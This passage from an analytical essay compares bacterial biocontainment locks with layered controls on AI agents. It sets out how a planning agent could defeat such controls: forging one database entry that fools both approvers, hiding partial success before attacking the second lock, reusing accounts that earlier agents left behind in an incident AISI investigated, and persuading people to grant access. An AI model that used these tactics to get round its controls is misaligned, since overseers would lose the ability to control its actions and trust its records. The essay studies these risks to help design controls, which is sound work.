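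The other assumption is that getting past only one lock is useless. That is true when both nutrients are missing, because a cell that has stopped needing one still dies without the other. But if the nutrients are only scarce, a cell that needs just one may grow faster than its neighbours. Its descendants could multiply into another billion cells, and about a thousand of those would get past the second lock. The odds of each step would be one in a million, compared with one in a trillion for getting past both locks at once.

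### Evolution and a planning agent

Evolution makes small, random changes to an existing design, and only those that help at once are likely to spread. A planning agent can read about both locks before it tries either, and look for what they have in common. It might notice that both of the company's approvers get their information from the same database, so one false entry would satisfy them both.

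A planner can also save its progress. Suppose each attempt to defeat a lock has a one-in-a-million chance of success. An agent that had to defeat two locks in the same attempt would need about a trillion attempts on average. If it could defeat one, hide its success and then start on the other, it would need about two million. Something similar happened in the incident that AISI investigated, where later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

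An AI system that can plan could also try to obtain the supply for itself. A bacterium that made its own synthetic amino acid would probably need several new enzymes at once, each useless without the others. The bacterial designs hold because evolution rarely produces such a set, but a planner is good at coordinating many steps towards a distant goal. If it understood the chemistry, it could make the molecule, as chemists already do to order, or it could persuade someone to give it access.

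Some differences between bacteria and AI agents favour the people who design locks for AI. A billion bacteria can fail to escape without affecting the one that succeeds, but an agent's failed attempt may alert its overseers, who can switch it off or change the lock. Designers can also vary the input. *Xenobiology for the Biocontainment of Synthetic Organisms* reports that researchers have used one adaptable piece of cellular machinery to put more than 100 different artificial amino acids into proteins, so different locks could require different supplies.

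It is harder to make a machine depend on human judgement than to make an enzyme depend on an amino acid, though. The amino acid holds the enzyme together, so only a molecule with the right shape can replace it. But a payment system needs only the manager's signature, and the agent's software would run just as well on a decision from a model that predicts what the manager would decide.

The comparison fits a training algorithm better than a planning agent, because training also reinforces whatever happened to work, without planning ahead. If the purchasing agent earned points only for orders with both a genuine approval and an independent check of the storeroom, forging one of them would earn nothing, so training would not reinforce it. Partial credit would undermine this, just as a trace of nutrient does. But a language model's attempts are much less random than mutations. Its training data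 already included accounts of forged approvals and storeroom fraud before it was trained on purchasing, so it may try both together far more often than multiplying their separate probabilities would predict.
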